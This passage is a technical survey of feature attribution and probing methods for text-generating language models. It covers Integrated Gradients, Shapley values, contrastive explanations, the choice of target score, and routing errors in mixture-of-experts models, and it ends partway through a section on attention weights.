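# Feature Attribution and Probing for Language Models That Generate Text

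## How language models generate text, and what attribution and probing measure

Feature attribution and probing are methods for studying how a neural network handles its input. An attribution method scores each part of an input, such as a word, by its influence on a chosen output. A probe is a small predictor trained on the network's internal vectors to test whether they contain information about some property, such as a word's part of speech. Researchers developed both methods largely on classifiers, which assign one label to each text. A language model writes a paragraph by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time, and each prediction becomes part of the input to the next.

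### From a prompt to a response

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which use one stack of layers to process the prompt (the text given to the model) and the response as a single sequence. For example, the prompt might be "The film was long and the plot was".

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one may be split into several. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), a software library for attribution on text generators, gives the example of "Explanation" becoming "Expl" and "anation". The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training.

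The vectors pass through a series of layers, each with an attention step and a feed-forward network. The attention step moves information between positions. For each position, the model computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from them, and adds the result to the position's own vector. The feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. A layer's output at one token position is called a hidden state. Because attention covers only the current and earlier positions, the hidden state at "film" depends only on "The film", while the hidden state at the final "was" can depend on the whole prompt.

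From that last position's hidden state in the top layer, the model computes one raw score, a logit $z_v$, for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

A decoding rule picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding all but the $k$ most probable tokens or after a temperature setting has sharpened or flattened the distribution. If sampling draws "thin", the software appends it to the input, and the model predicts what follows "The film was long and the plot was thin". This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The tokens produced so far form the generated prefix.

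Write $x$ for the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_T$ for the tokens of the response. The probability of the whole response is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, so it is exact. If "thin" has probability 0.2, and a full stop after "thin" has probability 0.5, the two-token response "thin." has probability 0.1. The product shrinks quickly as the response gets longer, so people usually work with its logarithm, which is a sum of one term per token.

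### Attribution on a sentiment classifier

The methods are easier to define on a model with one output, such as a sentiment classifier that takes in a film review and returns a score for each label. Let $F$ be its score for "negative". This is the target score, the single number that the attribution explains. The choice of target score is rarely controversial for a classifier.

The simplest attribution is the gradient. Words are discrete, but a word's embedding consists of continuous numbers, and the derivative of $F$ with respect to each number measures how fast the score would change if that number changed slightly. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) computed the absolute value of these derivatives for three recurrent networks, an older design that processes words one after another. On "I hate the movie", all three had high values at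 "hate". On "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network had high values only in the second clause. Yet it classified the whole sentence as very negative, and it confidently classified the second clause alone as positive. The first clause must therefore have driven the negative prediction, despite its low gradient values.

A common variant, input times gradient, multiplies each derivative by the input value, giving $x_i\,\partial F/\partial x_i$. In a linear model this is the coefficient times the feature, which is exactly what that feature adds to the total. In a deep network it can be badly misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$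 and stays there for all larger $x$. At $x=2$ its derivative is zero, so the gradient and input times gradient both assign $x$ zero attribution, even though $x$ is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

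In the one-variable case, with baseline 0 and input 2, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore ½, and multiplying by the distance 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, and completeness provides a way to check the result. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximated the integral to within 5 per cent, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Summing the attributions over the dimensions of a word's embedding gives one score per word and preserves completeness. Another common choice, taking the length of the vector of scores, loses both completeness and the sign.

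The baseline represents the absence of a signal, and there is no obviously right baseline for text. Sundararajan and colleagues used the all-zero embedding, reasoning that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, but acknowledged that it doesn't correspond to any valid input. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes on attribution, lists padding tokens and average embeddings among the alternatives and cautions that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

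Another way to measure a word's importance, without derivatives, is to delete the word, run the classifier again and record how far the score falls. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) did this with sentiment classifiers in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, measuring the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words had negative importance scores, meaning that the classifier did better without them. The most harmful word for one of their networks, with a score of −0.90, was "revelatory" in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", a sentence that human annotators had labelled negative. The failure makes sense because "revelatory" is a word of praise in a sentence whose verdict is "flat".

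Deleting one word at a time misses interactions: of two words that each suffice for the prediction, neither looks important alone. Two well-known methods delete many combinations instead. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, removes random subsets of words, records the classifier's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them, with more weight on versions close to the original text; the coefficients are the attributions. Applied to a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy, it gave high weights to "Posting" and "Host", which are debris from message headers. Shapley values, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory, average the effect of adding word $i$ over every subset $S$ of the other words:

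$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[F(S\cup\{i\})-F(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ words, and $F(S)$ is the score when only the words in $S$ are present. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and Shapley values both explain a prediction as a sum of per-feature effects. They also showed that, among explanations of this form, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions, one of which is essentially completeness. A 20-word review has about a million subsets, so in practice people estimate the average from a sample.

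Completeness does not prove that the credit has gone to the right place. Sundararajan and colleagues took the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller value, because it sets the minimum all along the line from baseline to input, while the Shapley calculation gives ½ to each. Both sets of scores add up to 1, and the researchers thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either. They did argue that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It also gives several sets of conditions that do single the method out, so the appeal of its scores depends on which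 conditions one accepts.

### Probing the same classifier

To probe the sentiment classifier, a researcher first freezes it, so that nothing done afterwards can alter its weights. She then runs some thousands of reviews through it and saves a hidden state $h$ from one layer for each, together with a label $z$ for the property of interest. The label need not be sentiment. It could be whether the review contains a negation, or, in the example that Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, uses, the part of speech of each word. On these pairs she fits a logistic regression,

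$$p(z=1\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are learned, and measures its accuracy on reviews that took no part in the fitting.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared linear probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. On the image classifier ResNet-50, probes that predicted the image's class were wrong 99 per cent of the time at the input and 31 per cent of the time at the last layer probed, improving at almost every layer in between. Later layers cannot add information about the image, because each layer only transforms what the layer below passes on. Alain and Bengio attributed the improvement to later layers rearranging the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. A linear probe thus measures how accessible a property is at a given layer.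 If the probe scores poorly, the property may still be present in a form that the probe cannot read. A good score needs controls, since even an untrained network can supply useful features.

Attribution relates a model's output to parts of its input, usually for one text at a time, while probing relates hidden states to labels across a dataset and doesn't need the model's output. A high attribution score for "hate" doesn't show what the intermediate layers computed from the word. Belinkov stresses that probes find correlations, so a sentiment classifier may not use parts of speech even if a probe can accurately predict them from its hidden states.

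### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap over a review, with "hate" in dark red, looks right to almost anyone. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. An explanation can be one without the other. In the sentence about the interesting plot, a heatmap centred on "hate" would have been both more faithful and more plausible than the gradient's. The explanation that highlights "Posting" and "Host" looks absurd but is faithful, because the classifier did rely on those words.

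Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings can measure only plausibility, because a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They extend this point to tests of whether explanations help people do a task. For example, a system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no method to be faithful on every input, since explanations simplify, and they would prefer that researchers measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

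### What changes when the output is a text

A classifier's prediction for a review has one set of attributions. Sarti and colleagues explain that a generated text has a matrix of them, with an entry for the influence of each input token on each generated token. Each generated token also becomes an input for the tokens after it, so the matrix gains inputs as generation continues.

In one of their tests, a translation model rendered "The teacher loses her job" in Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", turning "her" into "his". For the wrong word, *zijn*, input times gradient gave the English word "teacher" a score of 0.03 and *leraar*, the male form of "teacher" that the model had already generated, a score of 0.13. The English "her" still had the highest score, 0.21, so the scores only suggest that the early choice of a masculine noun helped cause the later mistake. An attribution restricted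 to the English sentence could not have suggested this, because it would not have scored *leraar*.

Sampling adds a complication that classifiers mostly lack. Given the same prompt and settings, the model computes the same probabilities each time, but it may sample "thin" on one run and "dull" on the next. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, note that a new random seed can therefore change the entire explanation. They propose methods that would explain the distribution over likely tokens instead of the single token drawn. Once the two runs produce different tokens, their generated prefixes differ, so their later attributions no longer concern the same input.

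Some properties, such as being polite, false or a refusal, belong to a whole response rather than to any single token, and the model has no logit for them. A researcher can attribute the log-probability of the response to the prompt, but that log-probability is specific to the exact wording, and an equally polite reply in other words would have a different one. Whole-response properties also complicate probing, because a 200-token response from a 40-layer model produces about 8,000 hidden states, while a researcher studying whether the response is false has only one label for all of them.

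## Choosing which output to explain and which tokens can receive credit

The simplest way to apply a classifier's attribution method to a language model is to treat each generated token as a separate classification, with the vocabulary tokens as labels. After "The film was long and the plot was", the target score might be the logit of "thin". At the next step, "thin" is part of the input, and the target score is the logit of the full stop. The attribution scores from each step form one row of a table.

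Inseq, Sarti and colleagues' library, produces this table. It lets the model generate a response, then runs the chosen attribution method on each token in turn. For models that process the prompt and the response in separate parts, a setting controls whether the attribution includes the generated prefix. Sarti and colleagues recommend including it in most cases. In one of their examples, a model answers the question "Does 3 + 3 equal 6?" with "yes" and then produces its end marker. The end marker depends on the "yes", which is part of the prefix.

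Users can also supply their own text and attribute it instead of the model's response. Sarti and colleagues did this with their Dutch mistranslation, replacing the masculine *leraar* with the gender-neutral *leerkracht* and the wrong pronoun *zijn* with the correct *haar* ("her"). The noun's score for the pronoun went up by 0.18. They caution that such results become less reliable as the supplied text differs more from what the model would write.

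With Captum, a library from Meta, the user chooses which parts of the prompt can receive credit. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". The user marks the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun as features and gives each a replacement, such as Seattle for Palm Coast. Replacing only the token "Palm" would produce a city that doesn't exist, and the model's reaction would reveal little about the city's role. Features can be any length, and in another test they were four worked examples placed before a film review that the model had to label. All four lowered the model's confidence in the correct label, "Positive", and the one that lowered it most was an example of a positive review.

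If the user names no target, Captum explains the most likely response. If the user gives a target text, the target score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For the target "playing golf, hiking, and cooking", Miglani and colleagues report separate Shapley values for the three interests. The city in the prompt, Palm Coast, scored 1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. If these are differences in log-probability, the city made golf about three times as probable. The three scores add up to −0.07, so a single score for all three interests would make the city look irrelevant. The model predicted "hiking" after reading "golf", so the city might have had a different effect on "hiking" at the start of the list.

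### The Attribution Contract

In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that attribution scores for a generative model have no fixed meaning until the analyst has specified five things: the output to explain, which may be one token or a whole response; which tokens can receive credit; the score used for the output, such as a logit or log-probability; what stays fixed while the method varies the rest of the input; and the process that generates the text. That process is usually left-to-right generation, but diffusion language models refine a whole sequence over many steps, so they have no next token to explain.

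Suppose that the prompt is "Translate to French: 'The dog is black.'" and the model answers "Le chien est noir." Nguyen distinguishes three questions about this answer:

| Question | Target score | Held fixed | Eligible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token: what helped the model predict "noir"? | log-probability of "noir" | nothing | prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Prompt-conditioned: given "Le chien est", which prompt tokens led to "noir"? | log-probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | prompt |
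| Span-level: which prompt tokens led to the sentence? | log-probability of "Le chien est noir" | the whole response | prompt |

In Nguyen's illustration, Integrated Gradients gives most of the credit to "Le chien est" for the next-token question and to "black" for the prompt-conditioned one. Both answers are reasonable. The prefix makes an adjective likely, and the masculine noun "chien" requires "noir" rather than the feminine "noire", while "black" determines the colour.

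Researchers often don't state which output they are explaining or which tokens can receive credit, and it isn't always easy to infer. Nguyen groups Inseq and Captum as tools that typically explain the next token and allow tokens in the prefix to receive credit. That fits Inseq, but Miglani and colleagues describe Captum as taking features from the prompt and summing log-probabilities over the target text, which is much closer to explaining a span.

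Holding the prefix fixed means keeping its real value in the input and excluding it from the inputs that the method varies. For Integrated Gradients, the baseline then contains the prefix's real embeddings. Holding the prefix fixed can give different scores from computing scores for all tokens and then hiding those of the prefix. Suppose the score is $F=ab+0.8c$, where $a$ and $c$ stand for prompt words and $b$ for a word in the prefix. All three are 1 in the actual input and 0 in the baseline. If all three vary, $a$ and $b$ receive 0.5 each for their product, while $c$ receives 0.8. If $b$ stays at 1, $a$ receives 1 and ranks above $c$. Holding the prefix fixed raises the scores of prompt words that work in combination with it, but not of those that act alone. A plain gradient taken at the actual input is unaffected, because the derivative with respect to $a$ is 1 whether or not $b$ can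 receive credit.

### Credit for the model's own words

Nguyen measured how much the choice of eligible tokens matters on the open model OLMoE-1B-7B, using 120 questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The model wrote answers of at most 16 tokens, always choosing the most probable token. For each generated token, Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients on its logit with an all-zero baseline, then summed the absolute scores for each part of the input. The generated prefix received 29 per cent of the total, the question 25 per cent and the system prompt (the standing instructions before the question) 10 per cent. The remaining 36 per cent went to template tokens, which mark where each part of the conversation begins and ends.

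Much of the template share went to the token that marks the beginning of the text. Attention weights must add up to one, and models tend to place surplus weight on this token even though it carries no content. Many researchers therefore drop such tokens. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), for example, excludes punctuation and formatting markers from its scores. Without the template tokens, the shares in Nguyen's experiment would be about 45 per cent for the prefix, 39 for the question and 16 for the system prompt. Dropping them makes the map easier to read, but the remaining scores no longer add up to the change in the target score.

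Nguyen then held the prefix fixed and ranked the prompt tokens again. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.63, where 1 would mean the same order, and their top-five lists overlapped by 56 per cent on average. Holding the prefix fixed therefore affected which prompt tokens looked important as well as how much total credit they received.

These numbers come from one attribution method and very short answers. In a response of several hundred tokens, the prefix would be longer than most questions and its share might be much larger, but Nguyen did not test this. OLMoE also switches between expert sub-networks along the Integrated Gradients path from the baseline, so numerical error may account for some of the disagreement between rankings.

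Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading a next-token map as if it showed how much the prompt mattered. Suppose that a model summarises a document and includes a fact that isn't in it. An engineer attributes the false word to everything before it and finds most of the credit on the preceding words of the summary and little on the document. The preceding words would probably receive a lot of credit in a correct summary too, since they determine what kind of word can come next, so the map doesn't show that they caused the mistake or that the document played no part in it. To find out which part of the document contributed to the false word, the engineer has to hold the summary so far fixed and let only the document receive credit. The engineer might then find a misleading passage in the document, whereas the first map could only have suggested a change to how the model generates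 text.

A passage may have influenced an earlier word of the summary, which in turn made the false word likely. The prompt-conditioned scores omit this indirect influence because they hold the prefix fixed. Walker and Ewetz (2025) try to recover it in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*.

### Logit, log-probability or probability

Even with the output and the eligible tokens settled, the analyst has to choose a number to explain. The logit of the generated token, its log-probability and its probability all seem to describe the same event, but they can give different attributions. By the softmax formula,

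$$\log p(v)=z_v-\log\sum_u e^{z_u}$$

The derivative of the last term is an average of the logit gradients, weighted by the tokens' probabilities:

$$\nabla\log p(v)=\nabla z_v-\sum_u p(u)\,\nabla z_u$$

When the target is the log-probability, an input gets credit only for raising the token's logit relative to the others. If a word in the prompt adds 3 to every logit, it gets a high score when the target is the logit but a score of zero when the target is the log-probability. Zero is the right score for explaining why the model produced this token, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

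Nguyen compared the three targets on the same 120 questions. The rank correlation between the prompt-token rankings was 0.57 for logit and log-probability, 0.62 for logit and probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability. The last figure is the strangest. The gradient of the probability is

$$\nabla p(v)=p(v)\,\nabla\log p(v)$$

The gradient of $p(v)$ is the gradient of $\log p(v)$ multiplied by $p(v)$, which is the same positive number for every input token. A gradient taken at the actual input therefore ranks the tokens in the same order for both targets, and so does input times gradient. Deleting one word at a time also gives the same order for both, because each target ranks words by how much probability remains after the deletion.

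The disagreement arises because Integrated Gradients averages over many points between the baseline and the actual input, and $p(v)$ changes along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i^{\,p}=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 p_\alpha(v)\,\frac{\partial\log p_\alpha(v)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $p_\alpha(v)$ is the token's probability at the point $\alpha$ on the path. With probability as the target, the parts of the path where the token is already likely count for much more. Suppose "capital" raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.0001 to 0.01 over the first half of the path, and "France" raises it from 0.01 to 0.5 over the second half. The changes in log-probability are 4.6 and 3.9, so "capital" gets more credit. The changes in probability are 0.0099 and 0.49, so "France" gets 98 per cent of the credit. Numerical error can add to this difference, but an exact calculation would not remove it.

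Studies sometimes change the target and the attribution method together. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses the logit for its gradient methods but the probability for erasure, so differences between the gradient and erasure results could come partly from the target. In both cases, the target is the next word in the story participants heard, whether or not the model would have predicted it. If that word has several tokens, the study normally explains only the first.

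For a longer output, *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* uses the summed log-probability as its target and gives credit only to input tokens. For methods that delete parts of the prompt, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores each prompt token by dividing the probability of the response given the full prompt by its probability without the information from that token, then taking the logarithm. A token that makes the response eight times as likely scores $\log 8\approx 2.1$.

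A sum over the response does not give its tokens equal influence. Since the probabilities add up to one, the gradient can also take this form:

$$\nabla\log p(v)=\sum_u p(u)\,\big(\nabla z_v-\nabla z_u\big)$$

The term for $u=v$ is zero, so the total weight on the remaining terms is $1-p(v)$. A token with probability 0.99 usually adds very little to a gradient of the summed log-probability, while one with probability 0.2 can add a lot. The gradient map of a response therefore tends to reflect the few places where the model could easily have written something else. This may be what the analyst wants, but it can mislead if the important part of the response is a name the model predicted with near certainty.

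Attribution can also explain the prediction without choosing a token. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same gradient method with three targets: the logit of one token, the direction in which the whole next-token distribution is easiest to change, and the length of the final hidden state, which controls how sharply the distribution peaks. The second target is suited to cases where the next token is one arbitrary choice among several, such as when the model could translate a line of Dante in many ways.

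Liu and colleagues tested the targets by blanking out the highest-scoring input tokens and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. In 10 of the 12 combinations of six models and two datasets, the better of the two targets that ignore the chosen token significantly outperformed both Integrated Gradients and input times gradient. Liu and colleagues suggest that these targets do well, even though they don't use the token being tested, because the context that moves the whole distribution is also what its likely tokens depend on. But the margins over their own single-logit version were often small, such as 1.32 against 1.30 for the smallest Llama model on one dataset. All three versions give unsigned scores, so they can't show whether a word counted for or against a token.

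### Why this token instead of another

A language model's choice of a word settles several things at once, including the word's part of speech, number and meaning. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) points out that a single attribution mixes the evidence for all of them. When GPT-2 completes "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", input times gradient gives the highest score to "from". That word supports "barking" because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it would support "walking" equally well.

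Their solution is to explain the difference between the logits of the generated token $a$ and an alternative $b$:

$$g_i=\nabla_{x_i}\,(z_a-z_b)$$

Subtracting one token's logit or log-probability from another's cancels evidence that supports both tokens equally. The softmax denominator also cancels, since $\log p(a)-\log p(b)=z_a-z_b$, so logits and log-probabilities give the same difference. The denominator does not cancel in a difference between plain probabilities, which Inseq offers as a contrastive target.

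Suppose that a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are". The input-times-gradient scores below are invented, and they leave out "to" and the second "the":

| Target | The | keys | cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| logit of "are" | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| logit of "is" | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "are" minus "is" | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

In the first row, "cabinet" strongly raises the logit of "are", but it raises the logit of "is" even more, as one would expect from a singular noun just before the verb. It is therefore evidence against the plural. "The" supports both verbs equally, so it does not affect the difference between their logits. Only "keys" favours "are" over "is".

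Subtracting one row from the other works here because input times gradient is linear in the target. It fails for methods that report the size of the gradient. If a word's gradient is $(1,0)$ for one token and $(0,1)$ for the other, both sizes are 1 and subtracting them gives zero. But the gradient of the logit difference is $(1,-1)$, so the word does affect the choice. For these methods, the analyst must subtract the logits before computing the attribution.

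Yin and Neubig tested whether contrastive scores give a high rank to the word that decides a point of grammar. They used 12 sets of sentence pairs. In one pair, "Many teenagers were helping themselves" is matched with the same sentence ending in "herself", and the deciding word is "teenagers". On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally ranked the deciding word higher than ordinary scores did. Some of the ordinary scores did no better than random numbers. The advantage tended to be larger when the deciding word was further from the verb or pronoun, as would be expected if ordinary scores favour the immediately preceding token. The test assumes that the model relies on the deciding word. If a model got the agreement right in some other way, a faithful explanation would fail the test.

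Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, over 4,000 trials. Accuracy was 61.4 per cent without an explanation, 64.0 per cent with input times gradient, and 65.6 per cent with its contrastive version. Erasure gave 63.1 per cent and contrastive erasure 64.6 per cent. The researchers report the contrastive gains as statistically significant, but the gains are small. When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, none of the explanations raised accuracy above 52.3 per cent, close to chance. The models are old now, but the argument for subtracting shared evidence doesn't depend on them.

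### Choosing the alternative

The choice of alternative determines which part of the decision the scores explain. Yin and Neubig found that "dog" was the main evidence for "barking" instead of "crying", while "stop" was the main evidence for "barking" instead of "walking", presumably because people tend to ask for barking to stop. In the French example, one would expect "black" to be the main evidence for "noir" instead of "blanc", and "chien" to be the main evidence for "noir" instead of "noire".

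An analyst doesn't have to consider every alternative separately, because one alternative can stand in for a whole distinction, such as gender or number. Yin and Neubig computed contrastive scores for common words against 10,000 alternatives and grouped the alternatives that gave similar scores. With "he" as the target, one group consisted of "she", "her", "herself" and other feminine pronouns. With "page", one group was mostly plural nouns. The groups for a single target can also be quite different from each other. For "black", one contained other colours and another contained words such as "Asian", "Italian" and "American". Someone studying how a model describes people would therefore learn little from contrasting "black" with another colour.

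Amara and colleagues suggest that people should select the tokens worth explaining, and note that function words often depend little on the meaning of what came before. A model's mistakes are an obvious place to start, but finding the right token and a good alternative is hard in a long response. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks. Four other language models proposed the first token at which each response went wrong, and people checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. Replacing the wrong token with the alternative had to put the response back on a correct course. The wrong token's logit also had to be at least 1 higher than the alternative's, which means the model preferred the wrong token by odds of at least about 2.7 to 1.

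Only about a fifth of the failures met these conditions, from 17 per cent on long tasks for AI agents to 41 per cent on mathematics problems. The rest may have had no single decisive token, or no replacement from which a model could recover. The results therefore apply only to mistakes that can be fixed by replacing one token.

Among those, the scores were often informative. In one case the user had forbidden commas, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote one where "and" would have worked. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but it received no negative score in this model, though it did in the larger Qwen3-4B. Tan and colleagues found that such neglect of relevant words was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks, and that scores generally became more negative in larger models. Some of that shift is expected whatever the larger models rely on, because if a model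 no longer prefers the wrong token, the logit difference is lower, and scores that roughly add up to it will tend to be lower too. It is more telling that the instruction's own score went from slightly positive or neutral to clearly negative.

Many of the mathematics failures remained unexplained. In one, Qwen3-0.6B had to continue the decimal expansion of $1.0175^{20}\approx 1.4$ and wrote 0 instead of 1. The contrast between the two digits is precise, but no word in the input favours one over the other. The mistake is in the calculation, and scores on input tokens can't show where it went wrong.

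## Gradient and relevance methods for next-token predictions

Deleting one token at a time requires a separate run of the model for every token. An analyst who has the model's weights can often get scores with less computation. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives by working backwards from the output, gives the derivative of a target score with respect to every token's embedding in a single pass. The forward pass also produces attention weights and hidden states, which show part of how information from each token reaches the prediction.

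### The path from the baseline to the prompt

Integrated Gradients takes the token embeddings, a baseline and a target score such as the logit of the next token. With 50 points on the straight path from the baseline to the embeddings, it needs 50 forward and backward passes for each generated token. A straight path suits images, where the points in between can be dimmed versions of the same picture, but a vector halfway between the embeddings of "good" and the padding token usually isn't the embedding of any word. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it handles real text.

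Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight line with a path that stays close to real words. The procedure starts at the actual word and picks an anchor word from its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. It adjusts any coordinate of the anchor that doesn't lie between the word and the baseline, and makes the result the next point on the path. The search then continues from the anchor. The attribution for coordinate $i$ adds up each gradient times the length of the step:

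$$\mathrm{DIG}_i(x)=\sum_{k}\frac{\partial F(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\,\big(x_i^{k+1}-x_i^k\big)$$

Completeness still holds, up to numerical error. On a sentiment classifier built on DistilBERT, a small model that reads text in both directions, the new path reduced the average distance to the nearest real word from 0.344 to 0.229. It also improved the rankings, as removing the top-scoring 20 per cent of words lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.310 on average, compared with 0.248 for the straight path. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) proposed another path near real words and also reported gains on sentiment classification and question answering.

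The discretized path's advantage may depend on the baseline. Sanyal and Ren used the padding token. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (Enguehard, 2023) used the mask token, which replaces hidden words during the training of models like DistilBERT. With that baseline, the straight path beat the discretized one by 0.445 to 0.384 on the same kind of test. Distance from real words therefore seems to matter less than Sanyal and Ren thought. GPT-2 and most other text generators have no mask token, so they can't use this baseline.

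Enguehard was more concerned that Integrated Gradients moves all the words at once, so that halfway along the path every word is half erased and the sentence may mean something else. Sequential Integrated Gradients moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real embedding, while the other words keep their real values. It scored 0.473 on the same test. It takes longer on longer texts, and 2,000 film reviews took about five days on one GPU for the larger model, BERT. Using fewer points reduces the computation. On sentences of about 25 words, 10 points per word took as much computation as ordinary Integrated Gradients with 250 points, and still gave slightly better rankings.

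There is a much cheaper way to get these word scores. Let $\bar{x}^{\,i}$ be the sentence with word $i$ masked. Enguehard notes that the attributions for the coordinates of word $i$ sum to

$$F(x)-F(\bar{x}^{\,i})$$

Apart from numerical error and a final rescaling, Sequential Integrated Gradients scores each word by how much the model's output score falls when a mask token replaces that word. Computing this directly takes one extra forward pass per word and no gradients. The method is therefore equivalent to erasing one word at a time, so it misses interactions between words, and its scores don't add up to the difference between the full sentence and a fully masked one, as they do in ordinary Integrated Gradients.

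Sanyal and Ren tested only sentiment classifiers, as did Enguehard. Enguehard suggested that the sequential method could also work on text generators, but did not try it.

### Paths that switch between experts

Mixture-of-experts models add a further problem for Integrated Gradients. In these models, a layer has many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through the few it scores highest. As Integrated Gradients moves the embeddings along its path, the router may switch experts, which makes the output jump. The gradients on either side of the jump don't include it.

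Suppose the target score rises smoothly by 1 along the path and jumps by another 2 when the router switches. The total change is 3, but Integrated Gradients accounts for only 1. Adding more points to the path doesn't help, because none of their gradients include the jump.

Nguyen measured this error on OLMoE with 60 questions. The completeness residual is the gap between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in the target score, expressed as a percentage of that change. It can exceed 100 per cent. In one condition, the router selected experts again at every point. In the other, Nguyen fixed the selection to the experts used for the real input but let their weights vary.

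| Points on the path | Median residual, routing recomputed | Median residual, routing frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | – |
| 50 | 121% | 37% |
| 200 | 47% | 17% |

Freezing reduced the residual for all 60 questions at 50 points and for 57 of them at 200. Switching between experts therefore explains much of the error but not all of it, since the residual with freezing was still 17 per cent, well above the 5 per cent that Sundararajan and colleagues usually achieved. A programming mistake is unlikely, because Nguyen's code gave the exact answer on a linear model. Pilot runs on two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, also had large, erratic residuals. Freezing changed these substantially but did not bring them down to a clean minimum.

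Freezing the choice of experts means that the attributions describe a modified model, because the real model would use different experts at the baseline. The two models agree at the actual input but not necessarily elsewhere on the path. An incomplete attribution can still rank tokens usefully. In a deletion test, Nguyen's rankings beat random ones for 91 per cent of generated tokens.

### What attention weights leave out

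Attention weights look like ready-made attributions. They cost nothing beyond the forward pass. An attention step computes the average

$$o=\sum_i \lambda_i v_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the weight on position $i$ and $v_i$ is its value vector, which the model computes from the hidden state there. A position with weight 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09. One with weight 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 contributes a vector of length 0.5. The weights alone would rank these two positions the wrong way round.

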